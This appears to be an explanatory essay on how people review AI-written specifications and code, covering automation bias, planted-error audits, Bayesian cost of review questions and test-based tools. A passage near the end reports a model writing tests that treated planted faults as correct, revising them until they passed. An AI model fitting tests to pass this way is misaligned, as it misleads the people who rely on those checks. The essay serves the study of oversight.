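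Plans resemble specifications in that both describe what somebody wants before the code exists, but plans are written in ordinary language, and much of their content concerns which files to change. Ten interviews are also too few to show how common these habits are. Felder and colleagues cite a longer-term study in which people reviewing code changes from AI agents approved more of them over time and wrote fewer comments. That fits complacency, although approvals would also rise if the agents got better.

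### Telling people to check

The easiest countermeasure is to remind reviewers to be careful. Skitka tested this in another simulator experiment with 144 students. Some students learned that they could check the aid's recommendations against the gauges and the map, while others learned that they had to. A third group was also told about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every recommendation.

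The word "Verify" made no difference to either kind of error, and the instruction to check had no significant effect. Learning about the errors reduced only errors of commission. Students in that group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 for students with the ordinary training. All groups missed unannounced events about equally often.

A short lesson is probably worth giving because it takes little effort, but students who had one still followed 43% of the wrong recommendations. The results also give little reason to think that a box labelled "I have read this specification" would improve a review. Omissions may be harder to prevent because nothing on the screen prompts the reviewer to look for them. Missing conditions are also a common fault in specifications.

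### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

A stronger measure is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca and colleagues call designs of this sort cognitive forcing. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) reports, in its survey of earlier work, that cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance on AI in decision-making.

Asking people to write their own specification first would usually be pointless, since many could not do it and the rest would gain little from the AI system. They could instead write down what should happen in a few cases before seeing the system's answers. For example, a user who asks to remove duplicates from a list may see 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 become 1, 2, 3, 4 and accept it because it seems sensible. If the user has already written 1, 3, 4, they will notice the conflict at once.

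Writing down expected results before the review takes more effort than approving an answer, even when the machine is right. A reviewer who writes three expected results for each of 30 specifications has to write 90 answers before starting the review. The method also covers only the cases the reviewer thinks of, so someone who never considers a full hash table will not write down what should happen when it is full. It should therefore work better against errors of commission than against omissions. The research that Liu and Gao cite did not involve formal specifications, so the method's benefit for them is still a guess.

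### Making checks cheaper

People are more likely to check something if checking is easy. Explanations from the AI system can help, but they can also make people trust a wrong answer more. According to Liu and Gao's summary of the research, which includes experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

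*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a better presentation makes errors easier to find. It analyses the answers of 125 university students who checked a language model's solutions to school mathematics problems. One problem was to find the area in square feet of a bathroom floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The solutions contained known errors, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a unit conversion mistake.

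Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats. One was plain text. The other three put a summary of the problem beside the solution, gave each quantity its own colour and let the student move through the steps. One of these showed the solution as text, one looked like computer code, and one was a diagram with lines connecting the quantities.

| Format | Correct judgements | Wrong step correctly identified | Average time per solution |
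|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The students made significantly more correct judgements with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three, so the diagram was not clearly better than the others. Time did not differ significantly between any two formats, so the experiment did not show that the interactive formats made checking faster or slower.

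Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, more than any group's average. The results for finding the wrong step are more convincing, because students could not get those right just by being suspicious. But because errors were so common, the experiment did not test whether the formats would keep a reviewer alert through fifty good specifications until a bad one appeared.

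The result also seems to conflict with the capture-the-flag experiment, where changing the format of a specification had no significant effect. The difference between the tasks may explain this. A student could check each step of a solution against the problem and the previous step, while the capture-the-flag participants had to look for a plan that the specification wrongly allowed, and none of the formats showed them where to find one. If so, better presentation would help reviewers more with faults visible in what a specification contains than with what it leaves out.

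Tools that make a specification or plan easier to review can also lengthen the review. Felder and colleagues built a tool that divides an agent's plan into parts, displays its assumptions and lets developers comment on each one. They compared it with the ordinary planning modes of two coding agents in an experiment with 16 developers. With the new tool, a larger share of the developers' changes concerned the software's required behaviour and how it would be tested. The developers reported more control but spent more time on review. The extra time may be worthwhile for an important specification, but a team that introduces such a tool to save time could be disappointed.

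### Planting known errors

Approval rates cannot show whether reviewers are paying attention. A direct way to find out is to insert errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large test of this kind. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to run a command. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

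Anthropic published the result to support replacing these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in a low figure. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a destructive command could not harm anything of their own. People might be more careful with their own files. On the other hand, the planted command was obviously dangerous, whereas a missing condition in a specification is often subtle.

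The same method would work well for specifications. A tool could take a correct sorting specification, remove the requirement that the output be a permutation of the input, and see whether the reviewer objects. Deliberate changes like this are called mutations. The tool would have to reveal each mutation right after the reviewer's decision and restore the original, or it could introduce the faults it was meant to guard against.

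Planting errors takes up review time, and a reliable estimate of the share a reviewer catches requires many of them. A reviewer who catches half of all errors could easily catch anywhere from two to eight of ten planted ones. Ten are enough to identify somebody who approves everything, but not to tell a fairly good reviewer from a very good one. The count also doesn't show whether a reviewer would catch kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

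Planted errors might keep reviewers attentive as well as measure their attention. If one specification in ten contains a planted fault, approving everything soon leads to visible mistakes, even if real faults are rare. Anthropic's study did not test this, since each tester saw only one dangerous command and the aim was to measure attention.

### Adding a second reviewer

How much a second reviewer helps depends on how independent the two reviewers' mistakes are. If each misses half of the faults independently, together they miss only a quarter, but if they both miss the same faults, the second reviewer adds nothing.

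In Skitka's experiment with 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, as pilot and co-pilot. Both members of a pair were responsible for watching the instruments, though the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students who worked alone.

One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when working in a group. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people had to detect brief flashes on a screen. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

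But the members of Skitka's pairs did not work independently. They shared one display, saw the same recommendations and gave a single response, which the pilot entered. The result is a reason not to count two people reviewing a specification together as a double check, but it does not show that separate reviews would fail. Reviewers might catch more if they worked apart and gave their verdicts before seeing each other's. That would take roughly twice as much of people's time, and it would still not help with faults that both reviewers tend to overlook, such as the missing requirement in "red U green" that so many students missed.

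A language model would be a cheaper second reviewer, but models also defer to what they are told. Liu and Gao gave models pairs of program functions, one with a security flaw and one with it repaired, along with notes from an analysis tool, some of which were false. When a note falsely said that a missing safety check was present, detection of real flaws fell by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that raised false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models were much more likely to look for the supposed problem and find that it wasn't there.

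Instructions in the prompt did not reliably correct this, much as the word "Verify" did not help Skitka's students. Having the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then showing it which notes were false, raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. The gain for another model was smaller and not statistically significant.

Liu and Gao studied how models, rather than people, review code for security flaws. Their findings suggest that a second reviewer of a specification should not see the first system's assurances, or that those assurances should at least be checked separately. A model that first reads "this specification has been checked and matches the request" is no longer giving an independent opinion.

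### Limiting the length of a session

Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This suggests that reviewers become less careful as they go on, and should stop before they have answered too many questions in a row. Anthropic did not compare short sessions with long ones, so this is not direct evidence for a limit. Some of the drop could also reflect differences between people, since testers who approve everything quickly get through more requests.

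Breaks may not be enough to prevent habituation, even if rest reduces it. Although doctors go home every day, they overrode a growing share of allergy alerts at the two medical centres over nine years. Vance and colleagues also found that habituation carried over to a new warning for reasons other than tiredness, so a rested reviewer may still treat an important question as routine.

A limit is easy to adopt when there are few specifications to review, but with many it means hiring more reviewers or waiting longer. It also would not solve most of the problem, since the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

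Asking reviewers for approval less often might help more. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to run a command, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Plans may be wrong more often than commands. But users also see plans less often, and each plan determines more of the work, so they have a better reason to read it.

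## How much an answer confirms and what it costs

We can use probability theory to calculate how much an answer reduces uncertainty about a specification and whether it is worth the reviewer's time. The one-line date pattern that GPT-5 wrote for Prasad and colleagues is small enough to illustrate the calculation.

### Two questions about one pattern

The request was for dates in the form dd-mm-yyyy, and this is the pattern:

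`^(0[1-9]|1[0-2])-(0[1-9]|[12][0-9]|3[01])-(\d{4})$`

The first pair of round brackets matches a number from 01 to 12, the second matches 01 to 31, and the third matches any four digits. The pattern therefore matches dates with the month first.

Suppose dates should be written with the day first, but a machine-generated pattern puts the month first. A reviewer could check the pattern by deciding whether particular dates should match. The date 05-06-2025 should match, because 5 June is a valid date, but both the generated pattern and a correct one accept it, so this answer doesn't help to tell them apart. The date 25-12-2025 should also match, and the generated pattern exposes its fault by rejecting it, because there is no 25th month.

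A question about a random date in 2025 would miss the fault 39% of the time, because both patterns accept every date with a day number of 12 or lower, and 144 of the year's 365 dates fit that description.

### Updating with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a specification is right, given an answer. It compares how often that answer would occur if the specification were right with how often it would occur if the specification were wrong. The percentages here are illustrative. Suppose that 80 of every 100 such patterns are right and the other 20 have the day and month swapped.

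Somebody reads the pattern and approves it. Siu and colleagues found that people judge valid specifications much better than faulty ones, so assume that this reader approves 90% of right patterns and 70% of wrong ones. That makes 72 of the 80 right patterns and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. Of the 86 approved patterns, 72 are right, or 84%. As a formula:

P(right | approved) = (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.84

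Now suppose the reviewer judges 25-12-2025 instead and misjudges one date in twenty. The reviewer's answer will agree with 95% of the right patterns and 5% of the wrong ones, which is 76 right patterns and 1 wrong one. Agreement raises the probability that the pattern is right to 76/77, or about 0.99. For 05-06-2025, agreement is equally likely whether the pattern is right or wrong, so the probability stays at 0.8.

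| Check | Probability that the pattern is right after approval or agreement | After rejection or disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole pattern | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Judging 05-06-2025 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Judging 25-12-2025 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

A pattern the reader rejects is still more likely to be right than wrong, because the reader rejects 8 right patterns and only 6 wrong ones.

The strength of an answer as evidence depends on how much more likely that answer is when the pattern is right than when it is wrong. Approval is 1.29 times as likely for a right pattern as for a wrong one (90/70), whereas agreement about 25-12-2025 is 19 times as likely (95/5). It would take about twelve independent approvals to provide as much evidence as one agreement about that date.

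The date does this well only because the calculation assumes a single possible fault. Suppose 15 of the 20 wrong patterns swap the day and month, and the other 5 have an unrelated fault, such as accepting 31-02-2025. A question about Christmas Day cannot detect those 5, so agreement raises the probability only to 0.93.

### Bits per answer

When there are more than two candidates, each yes-or-no answer rules out those that don't fit it. At best, the question splits the candidates evenly, so either answer rules out half. Identifying one of k equally likely candidates therefore takes at least log2 k answers on average, which is two for four candidates, three for eight and about ten for a thousand. A reliable yes-or-no answer provides one bit of information when both answers are equally likely beforehand.

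Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, analyses the strategy of always asking the question that splits the remaining candidates most evenly. Sometimes no question splits them evenly. Suppose a shop closes for one month a year, and each of twelve candidate patterns leaves out a different month. Four yes-or-no answers could be enough in principle, since log2 12 is about 3.6. But each date tests only one month, so the reviewer may have to judge eleven dates. Eleven is the maximum if the answers are error-free, because each question that separates two candidates eliminates at least one, as *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* proves for its own method. Asking which month the shop closes would settle the matter in one answer, because an answer with twelve options can carry about 3.6 bits.

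Unreliable answers carry less information. MacKay, in *Introduction to Information Theory*, gives the example of a disk drive that flips each stored bit with the same probability f. A reviewer who gives the wrong answer with probability f can be treated the same way. Each answer then carries at most 1 − H(f) bits, where

H(f) = −f log2 f − (1 − f) log2 (1 − f)

If one answer in ten is wrong, H(f) is about 0.47, so an answer carries at most about 0.53 bits. The last column of the table shows a rough minimum for the average number of answers, which is the three bits needed to distinguish eight candidates divided by the bits per answer.

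| Wrong answers | Most bits per answer | Answers needed for eight candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 3 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 6 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 11 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 25 |

These figures assume that a reader is as likely to accept a wrong pattern as to reject a right one. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) also covers the case where the two error rates differ, which better fits a reader with affirmation bias. For the reader who approves 90% of right patterns and 70% of wrong ones, the same kind of calculation gives at most about 0.05 bits per verdict.

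In practice, people answer many more questions than the minimum. In a study by Prasad and colleagues, participants used PICK to choose among 3, 7 or 9 temporal-logic formulas. Those who found the right one needed a median of 8, 16 and 14 judgements respectively. If every answer had been correct and every question had split the remaining candidates as evenly as possible, 2, 3 and 4 would have been enough. Some of the extra judgements are by design, because PICK does not drop a candidate after a single answer.

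### How mistakes add up

A tool that discards every candidate contradicted by an answer will discard the correct one at the reviewer's first mistake. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of no mistakes is about 81% over four questions (0.95^4) and about 36% over 20 (0.95^20). Asking more questions can therefore make the final choice less reliable.

One remedy is to ask every question three times and go with the majority. This cuts the error rate per question from 5% to about 0.7%, so the chance of getting all four questions right rises to 97%, but the reviewer has to give twelve answers instead of four.

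Nowak shows that it is more efficient to keep every candidate and adjust its probability with Bayes' rule. Suppose four candidates start at 0.25 each, and two questions each split them evenly. With a 5% error rate, the candidate that fits both answers rises to 0.90, two others fall to 0.05 and the last falls to 0.0025. If a third question separates the leader from the other three and the answer favours the leader, it reaches 0.99. If the answer goes against the leader, three candidates end up at about a third each, since each conflicts with one answer. The right candidate has not been discarded, so further questions can still bring it back to the top.

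*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) applies this method in APEL, a tool that lets people choose among database queries they cannot read. APEL shows them a tiny example database and asks which result is correct. It searches for a database on which the plausible queries give different results, and scores each question by the expected reduction in uncertainty about the right query. If all the queries give the same result, the score is zero, as for 05-06-2025. Zhong and colleagues initially assumed that people would know the right result 70% of the time and otherwise pick at random. In their study, 11 students with no experience of the query language chose correctly 72% of the time.

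### What noisy binary search adds

Ordinary binary search finds a name in a sorted list by repeatedly comparing it with the middle entry and discarding half of the list. In noisy binary search, each comparison has a fixed chance of being wrong. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) compares this to sending a message over an unreliable line. It reports that for a long list of n names, log2 n divided by the bits per answer gives the average number of questions needed, and that this many is enough. The last column of the table above uses this calculation.

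Being confident in the result takes additional questions. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, prove an upper limit for finding a point in a network when each answer points towards it. If H is the initial uncertainty in bits and δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong result, the average number of questions need not exceed

(H + log2(1/δ) + 1) / (bits per answer)

For eight equally likely possibilities, 10% wrong answers and a 1% chance of a wrong result, this comes to about 20 questions, compared with about 6 in the table. The figure is only a guide, because candidate specifications don't form such a network and 20 is an upper limit. But *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that, for sorted lists, being confident in the result requires extra questions. A reviewer may find the leading candidate fairly quickly and then spend most of the session confirming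 it.

### When another question is worth asking

The total expected cost of a review is the reviewer's time plus the expected loss from accepting a wrong specification:

total cost = c × n + L × e

Here c is the cost of one question, n is the number of questions, L is the loss from an accepted error and e is the probability that the accepted specification is wrong. One more question is worth asking if it is expected to reduce L × e by more than c:

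c < L × (e now − expected e after the next answer)

Suppose that accepting the wrong date pattern would waste five hours (300 minutes), and that a day-first pattern is ready as the alternative. Without any check, e is 0.2 and the expected loss is 60 minutes. If the reviewer judges whether 25-12-2025 is valid, they keep the first pattern if it fits their answer and switch if it doesn't. They then end up with the wrong pattern only if their answer is wrong, which happens 5% of the time, so the expected loss falls to 15 minutes. The question is worth asking because it takes a few seconds and reduces the expected loss by 45 minutes.

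By the same measure, asking the reader to approve or reject the whole pattern has no value. Their answer changes the probability, but even after a rejection the first pattern is still more likely, at 0.57, so they would keep it either way. A question is useful only if at least one possible answer would change what happens next. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes this point about AI assistants, but adds that questions can also serve other purposes, such as politeness.

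*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to AI agents that must decide whether to question a user or act. A language model estimates how likely each possible intention is and how each answer would change those estimates. The agent asks the question whose expected benefit most exceeds its cost, and stops asking when no question's does. In tests that included guessing games, medical diagnosis and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

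This rule has the advantage of taking the stakes into account. APEL, by contrast, stops when one query passes a probability of 0.9, or after three questions. With a fixed threshold like this, a pattern for sorting holiday photos needs the same confidence as one for scheduling medication.

Dong and colleagues' method looks only one question ahead, which can end a review too early. After the reviewer and the pattern agree on 25-12-2025, the probability that the pattern is right is 0.99. A disagreement about a second separating date, such as 26-12-2025, would return this to 0.8, and the reviewer would still keep the pattern. The second question can still be useful, even though neither answer alone would change the choice, because a disagreement would make a third question worth asking, and that one could change the choice. Counting this possibility, the second question is worth asking if each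 question takes less than about 2.6 minutes. If an accepted error wasted 50 hours instead of 5, the limit would be 26 minutes.

In the APEL study, a batch of 30 requests, averaging 1.84 questions each, took a student one to two hours. That is roughly one to two minutes per question, including reading the request and the database.

The burden of a question also depends on when it arrives. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study several AI agents that put their questions to the same person. They count the interruption, the time needed to answer, and delays to the agents' other work separately. They prove that no ranking based on each agent's own situation is always best, because one question can hold up a more urgent one. In simulations with three or four tasks, their method of coordinating the questions cut the total cost by 18% to 31% on average compared with three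 common rules. Their model assumes that every answer is correct, so it doesn't account for the risk of a mistake.

### What the model leaves out

All these calculations assume a fixed error rate, but people may make more mistakes as they tire. Suppose the rate starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point with each question. The chance of no mistakes over 20 questions is then 4% instead of 36%, and the last answer carries at most 0.2 bits instead of 0.7. Some of the students who used APEL found the work boring and said they would not want to do it again. A few questions required tedious arithmetic, such as adding 170,115 and 50,456.

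The error rate also depends on the question. Prasad and colleagues note that the date 10-10-2012 might separate two patterns well for technical reasons, but it doesn't show a person whether the day or the month comes first. The order is obvious in 22-04-2012, even though that date might separate the patterns less well. The question that best separates the patterns is therefore not always the best one to ask. APEL partly addresses this problem by limiting its example databases to 30 records and preferring smaller ones.

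A more serious problem is that one person's mistakes are rarely independent, although Nowak and Dereniowski and colleagues both assume they are. A reviewer who is used to American dates may misread the request and judge every date with the month first. Asking about 25-12-2025 three times, or about three different dates in late December, would produce the same mistake three times. With independent mistakes, two agreements would raise the probability that the pattern is right from 0.8 to 0.999. If the entire 5% error rate came from reviewers with this misunderstanding, the second agreement would add nothing and the probability would stay at 0.99. Zhong and colleagues later estimated a separate error rate for each student and each type of database. This helps identify careless people, but their model treats wrong answers as random choices, so it cannot represent a misreading that several people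 share.

The calculation can also go wrong when none of the candidates is right. The candidates' probabilities always add up to one, so a wrong candidate's probability can get close to one just because the others are worse. In the APEL study, the list contained a correct query for only 88% of the requests.

Nowak proposes a procedure for this situation that uses a third of the questions to separate the candidates, a third on randomly chosen cases and a third on cases where the winners from the first two sets disagree. It is designed to find the best candidate available, which may still be wrong. In the general case, its guarantee allows an extra error of up to √(3/n) after n questions. Reducing this to ten percentage points takes 300 answers, far more than most reviewers would give.

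The date example shows how easily a missing candidate can go unnoticed. Suppose the only candidates are the month-first pattern and a loose one that accepts any digits in the right places, and they start out equally likely. When the reviewer says that 25-12-2025 should match, the loose pattern's probability rises to 0.95. Accepting a second, similar date raises it to 0.997, even though the loose pattern also accepts 99-99-2025. If the second date had been 99-99-2025 and the reviewer had rejected it, both candidates would be back at 0.5. The calculation would treat one of the two answers as the reviewer's mistake, although both were correct and the right pattern was not among the candidates.

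## Approving or rejecting test cases

A reviewer can check a specification without reading it, by judging test cases. Each test case pairs an input with its expected output. Someone who cannot read a formal definition of "shared elements" can still see that the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 share 2 and 3. A computer then compares the reviewer's answers with the program or the specification.

### How TiCoder works

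Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, use this method to choose among programs from a language model. Their tool, TiCoder, works as follows:

1. The user describes a function in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes several programs and, from the same description, several tests.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every program and picks the test that divides the programs most evenly.
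4. The user answers "yes" if the test's output is right, "no" if it is wrong, or "undefined" if the function isn't meant to handle that input (the square root of a negative number, for example).
5. After a "yes", TiCoder drops every program that gives a different output. After a "no", it drops every program that gives the output shown. After "undefined", it drops nothing.

TiCoder repeats steps 3 to 5 until it reaches a set number of questions or runs out of useful tests. The user then receives the remaining programs and the approved tests, which developers can rerun whenever the code changes.

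TiCoder ranks tests by how evenly they split the programs because, as the previous section explained, an answer is more useful when it separates the possibilities. It counts the programs that pass a test and those that fail, then divides the smaller number by the larger. With ten programs, a test that five pass and five fail scores 1, a test that two pass and eight fail scores 0.25, and a test that all ten pass scores 0.

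The score leaves out programs that crash, so TiCoder can waste a question. In one task, the highest-scoring test used an empty list. Of 80 programs, 8 passed it, 11 failed it and 61 crashed. The reference program crashed too, so the right answer was "undefined" and TiCoder could not drop any programs.

### The shared elements of two lists

Lahiri gives the example of a user who asks for a function to "find the shared elements from two lists". In the first test, the lists are [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] and the output is [2, 3]. The user answers "yes". In the second, the lists are [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] and the output is [2, 2]. The user answers "no" because they don't want duplicates.

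The table shows what four possible programs would return for these inputs.

| Program | Output for 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 | Output for 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns each shared value once | 2, 3 | 2 |
| Returns shared values with their duplicates | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Returns shared values that occur only once in each list | 2, 3 | Empty list |
| Returns every value from either list | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3 |

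The "yes" eliminates only the last program, and the "no" eliminates the one that returns duplicates. Lahiri concludes that the user has now made clear that the result should be a set, a collection without duplicates. But the third program also remains, because the user has rejected 2, 2 without giving the correct output.

A second version of TiCoder asks the user to supply the output. Writing "2" for the second input would eliminate the third program as well. Each answer gives TiCoder more information, but the user has to work out the output instead of recognising it.

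### The user study

Fakhoury and colleagues tested both versions with 15 programmers. Lahiri describes them as professional developers, but nine came from academia. Each participant did three short Python tasks: checking whether a string is two runs of lowercase letters joined by an underscore, finding the smallest number missing from a sorted list, and finding the largest product of a rising run of numbers.

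Each task came with one correct program and four faulty attempts by GPT-3.5-turbo. Participants had up to 15 minutes to decide which program, if any, was correct. For one task they saw all five programs at once. For another they first approved or rejected two tests, and for the third they first wrote the expected outputs of two tests. In the last two cases, TiCoder then removed the programs that conflicted with their answers. The researchers varied which task went with which method.

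| | No tests | Approving or rejecting tests | Writing the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluations of the code | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time per task | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported cognitive load (0 to 100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the rise to 64% was not. Both versions significantly reduced cognitive load, which participants reported by rating factors such as mental demand, effort and stress. Judging the tests did not significantly change how long the work took.

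These percentages come from only 15 attempts with each method. The researchers also chose tests that would eliminate one or two of the faulty programs, leaving three or four to inspect. A random guess is right 20% of the time with five programs, 25% with four and 33% with three, so shorter lists could explain a small part of the gain. Participants could also read and run the remaining programs, so the study shows that tests help people review code, but not how well people would do with the tests alone.

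### Results with other models, and what has changed since

To cover more tasks, Fakhoury and colleagues replaced the user with a correct reference program that answered every question. They tested seven models, from the small CodeGen-6B to GPT-4-turbo, on two collections of Python problems. For each problem, a model wrote 100 programs and 50 tests. The table gives results for three of the models on MBPP, which has 427 beginner-level problems, when the simulated user only approved or rejected tests.

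| Model | Correct without questions | After one question | After five questions | At least one of 100 programs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-6B | 15% | 29% | 54% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 62% | 75% | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 70% | 81% | 83% | 87% |

TiCoder cannot exceed the figures in the last column, because it only selects from programs the model already wrote. GPT-4-turbo got close to that limit after one question. The figures are optimistic because the simulated user never made a mistake.

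Giving the model a test along with the request also helped, but slightly less than TiCoder. With GPT-4-32k, another of the models, one test in the prompt raised accuracy on MBPP from 67% to 78%, while one TiCoder question raised it to 82%. A model can write a program that fails a test in its prompt, whereas TiCoder runs the programs and removes those that fail.

All these models are now old, and stronger ones make fewer obvious mistakes on small functions like these. People also use models differently. Lahiri recalls that when the first such models appeared in 2021, they suggested a few lines at a time and developers reviewed each suggestion. Agents now write and test whole features, and some users never look at the code, so a few approved tests may be the only part of the work that a person has checked.

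Ambiguous requests remain a problem for stronger models. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) reports that ambiguity makes programs differ more, both between models and between attempts by the same model. TiCoder depends on that variation. If a user asks to "remove duplicates" and all 100 programs keep one copy of each number, no test will distinguish them, and TiCoder will have no basis for asking whether the user wanted to remove every copy of a repeated number.

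### Generating tests for Alloy specifications

Tests can also check a specification directly. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) had language models write tests for specifications written in Alloy, a language for describing things and the relations between them. Each test describes a small imaginary situation that the specification should accept if the test is positive and reject if it is negative.

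One of their examples is a university database with the requirement "only students can be enrolled in courses". GPT-5 wrote a positive test in which a student is enrolled in a course, and a negative test in which a professor who isn't a student is enrolled in two courses. If somebody gets the requirement backwards and specifies that every student must be enrolled in a course, the negative test exposes the mistake, because this specification accepts the professor's enrolment.

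Another wrong specification forbids professors from enrolling in any course. It passes both tests, but in this database a person can be a professor and a student at the same time, and such a person should be able to enrol. A third test, in which someone who is both is enrolled in a course, would catch the mistake. It was the most common one among Cunha and Macedo's students.

Negative tests may also reduce affirmation bias, because they show reviewers unacceptable cases they might not have looked for.

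Cunha and Macedo asked GPT-5 for three positive and three negative tests for each of 43 requirements. Of the 258 tests, 247 (96%) were valid, meaning that they ran and agreed with a hidden correct specification. For this result, they showed the model several examples of Alloy tests. The share fell to 79% with one example and 46% with none, mostly because of syntax errors. The whole set cost $3.56 to generate.

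They then ran the tests on thousands of wrong specifications that students had written over the years.

| Tests per requirement | Wrong specifications that passed every test |
|---|---|
| 1 positive, 1 negative | 38.1% |
| 2 positive, 2 negative | 17.0% |
| 3 positive, 3 negative | 9.9% |
| 4 positive, 4 negative | 7.5% |
| 5 positive, 5 negative | 6.4% |

The later tests add much less than the early ones. Even with ten tests, GPT-5 caught every wrong specification for only 5 of the 35 requirements in that comparison. Two positive and two negative tests would have been enough for most requirements, but finding the right four requires knowing in advance what mistakes people will make.

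These results did not involve a human reviewer. Cunha and Macedo counted only requirements for which every generated test was valid, and they checked validity against the hidden specification. In practice a person would have to judge the tests, and ten tests for each of 43 requirements would mean 430 judgements.

### Using existing tests to check Dafny contracts

Many software projects already have tests, which could save the reviewer from judging new ones. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) uses existing tests to check contracts that language models write in Dafny.

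The method works because, when a test calls a function, the Dafny verifier ignores the function's code and uses only its contract. The verifier can prove the test's expected result only if that result follows from the contract, so a test that would normally check code checks the specification instead.

Faria and colleagues illustrate this with a function that searches a list for a value and returns a position where it occurs, or −1 if it is absent. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a contract with two conditions. If the result is −1, the value is not in the list, and if the result is zero or more, the value is at that position. The code meets this contract, but so would a program that always returned −7. The test failed because the verifier could not prove from the contract that searching for 2 in the list 3, 2, 1, 3 gives position 1 (positions start at 0). Adding a condition that the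 result is at least −1 fixes the contract.

In another attempt, the model's contract also required the result to be the *first* position where the value occurs. The request did not include this requirement, so the contract was unsound. The proof succeeded anyway, because the code happened to return the first position. The ordinary tests passed too, since the one that searched for the value 3 accepted either position 0 or position 3. To catch this fault, Faria and colleagues add tests that are supposed to fail. If the verifier can prove that searching for the value 3 returns position 0, the contract is too strict, because position 3 would also be correct.

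Faria and colleagues tried the method on 110 small programs. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, working in parallel, produced contracts and proofs that passed the verifier for 108 of them (98.2%), within eight attempts each. GPT-4, from the generation of models used with TiCoder, succeeded on 34.5% of the programs in ten attempts. The researchers compared the contracts for all 110 programs with expert versions and found 106 (96.4%) logically equivalent. Of the other four, one set too strict a requirement on the result and three left out a restriction on the input. After the researchers added tests that were supposed to fail, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four.

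The tests caught some weak contracts that a proof alone would have missed. In 7 of the 165 failed attempts that the researchers examined, the code met its contract, but the contract was too weak to pass the tests.

Results might be worse in a typical project. Faria and colleagues had refined the tests in their collection to expose faulty specifications, and the models were given those tests when writing the contracts. A model can fit a contract to the tests it is given, so passing them is weaker evidence than passing tests withheld from it. The method also depends on someone having written correct expected results.

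### Inputs that no test covers

A specification that passes a finite set of tests may still be wrong for other inputs. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) measured how often this happened with postconditions written by several language models. Of the postconditions by Claude 3.7 that passed all the hand-written tests, 9.6% failed when the researchers added automatically generated ones. More tests would presumably have exposed more faults.

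### Wrong expected outputs

A generated test may pair an input with the wrong output, but this does no harm if the reviewer notices. In TiCoder's underscore task, both tests had wrong outputs, and one accepted "Hello_world" despite its capital letter. Every participant asked to approve or reject them correctly rejected them, which helped eliminate faulty programs.

The danger is greater when nobody reviews the tests. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past changes to three large Python projects. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests from the faulty code, revising each one for up to six rounds until it passed. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests treated the fault as correct behaviour, while only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. In one case, the planted fault made an ordinary function call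 raise an error, and the model wrote a test that required the error, so the test would fail if someone later fixed the fault.

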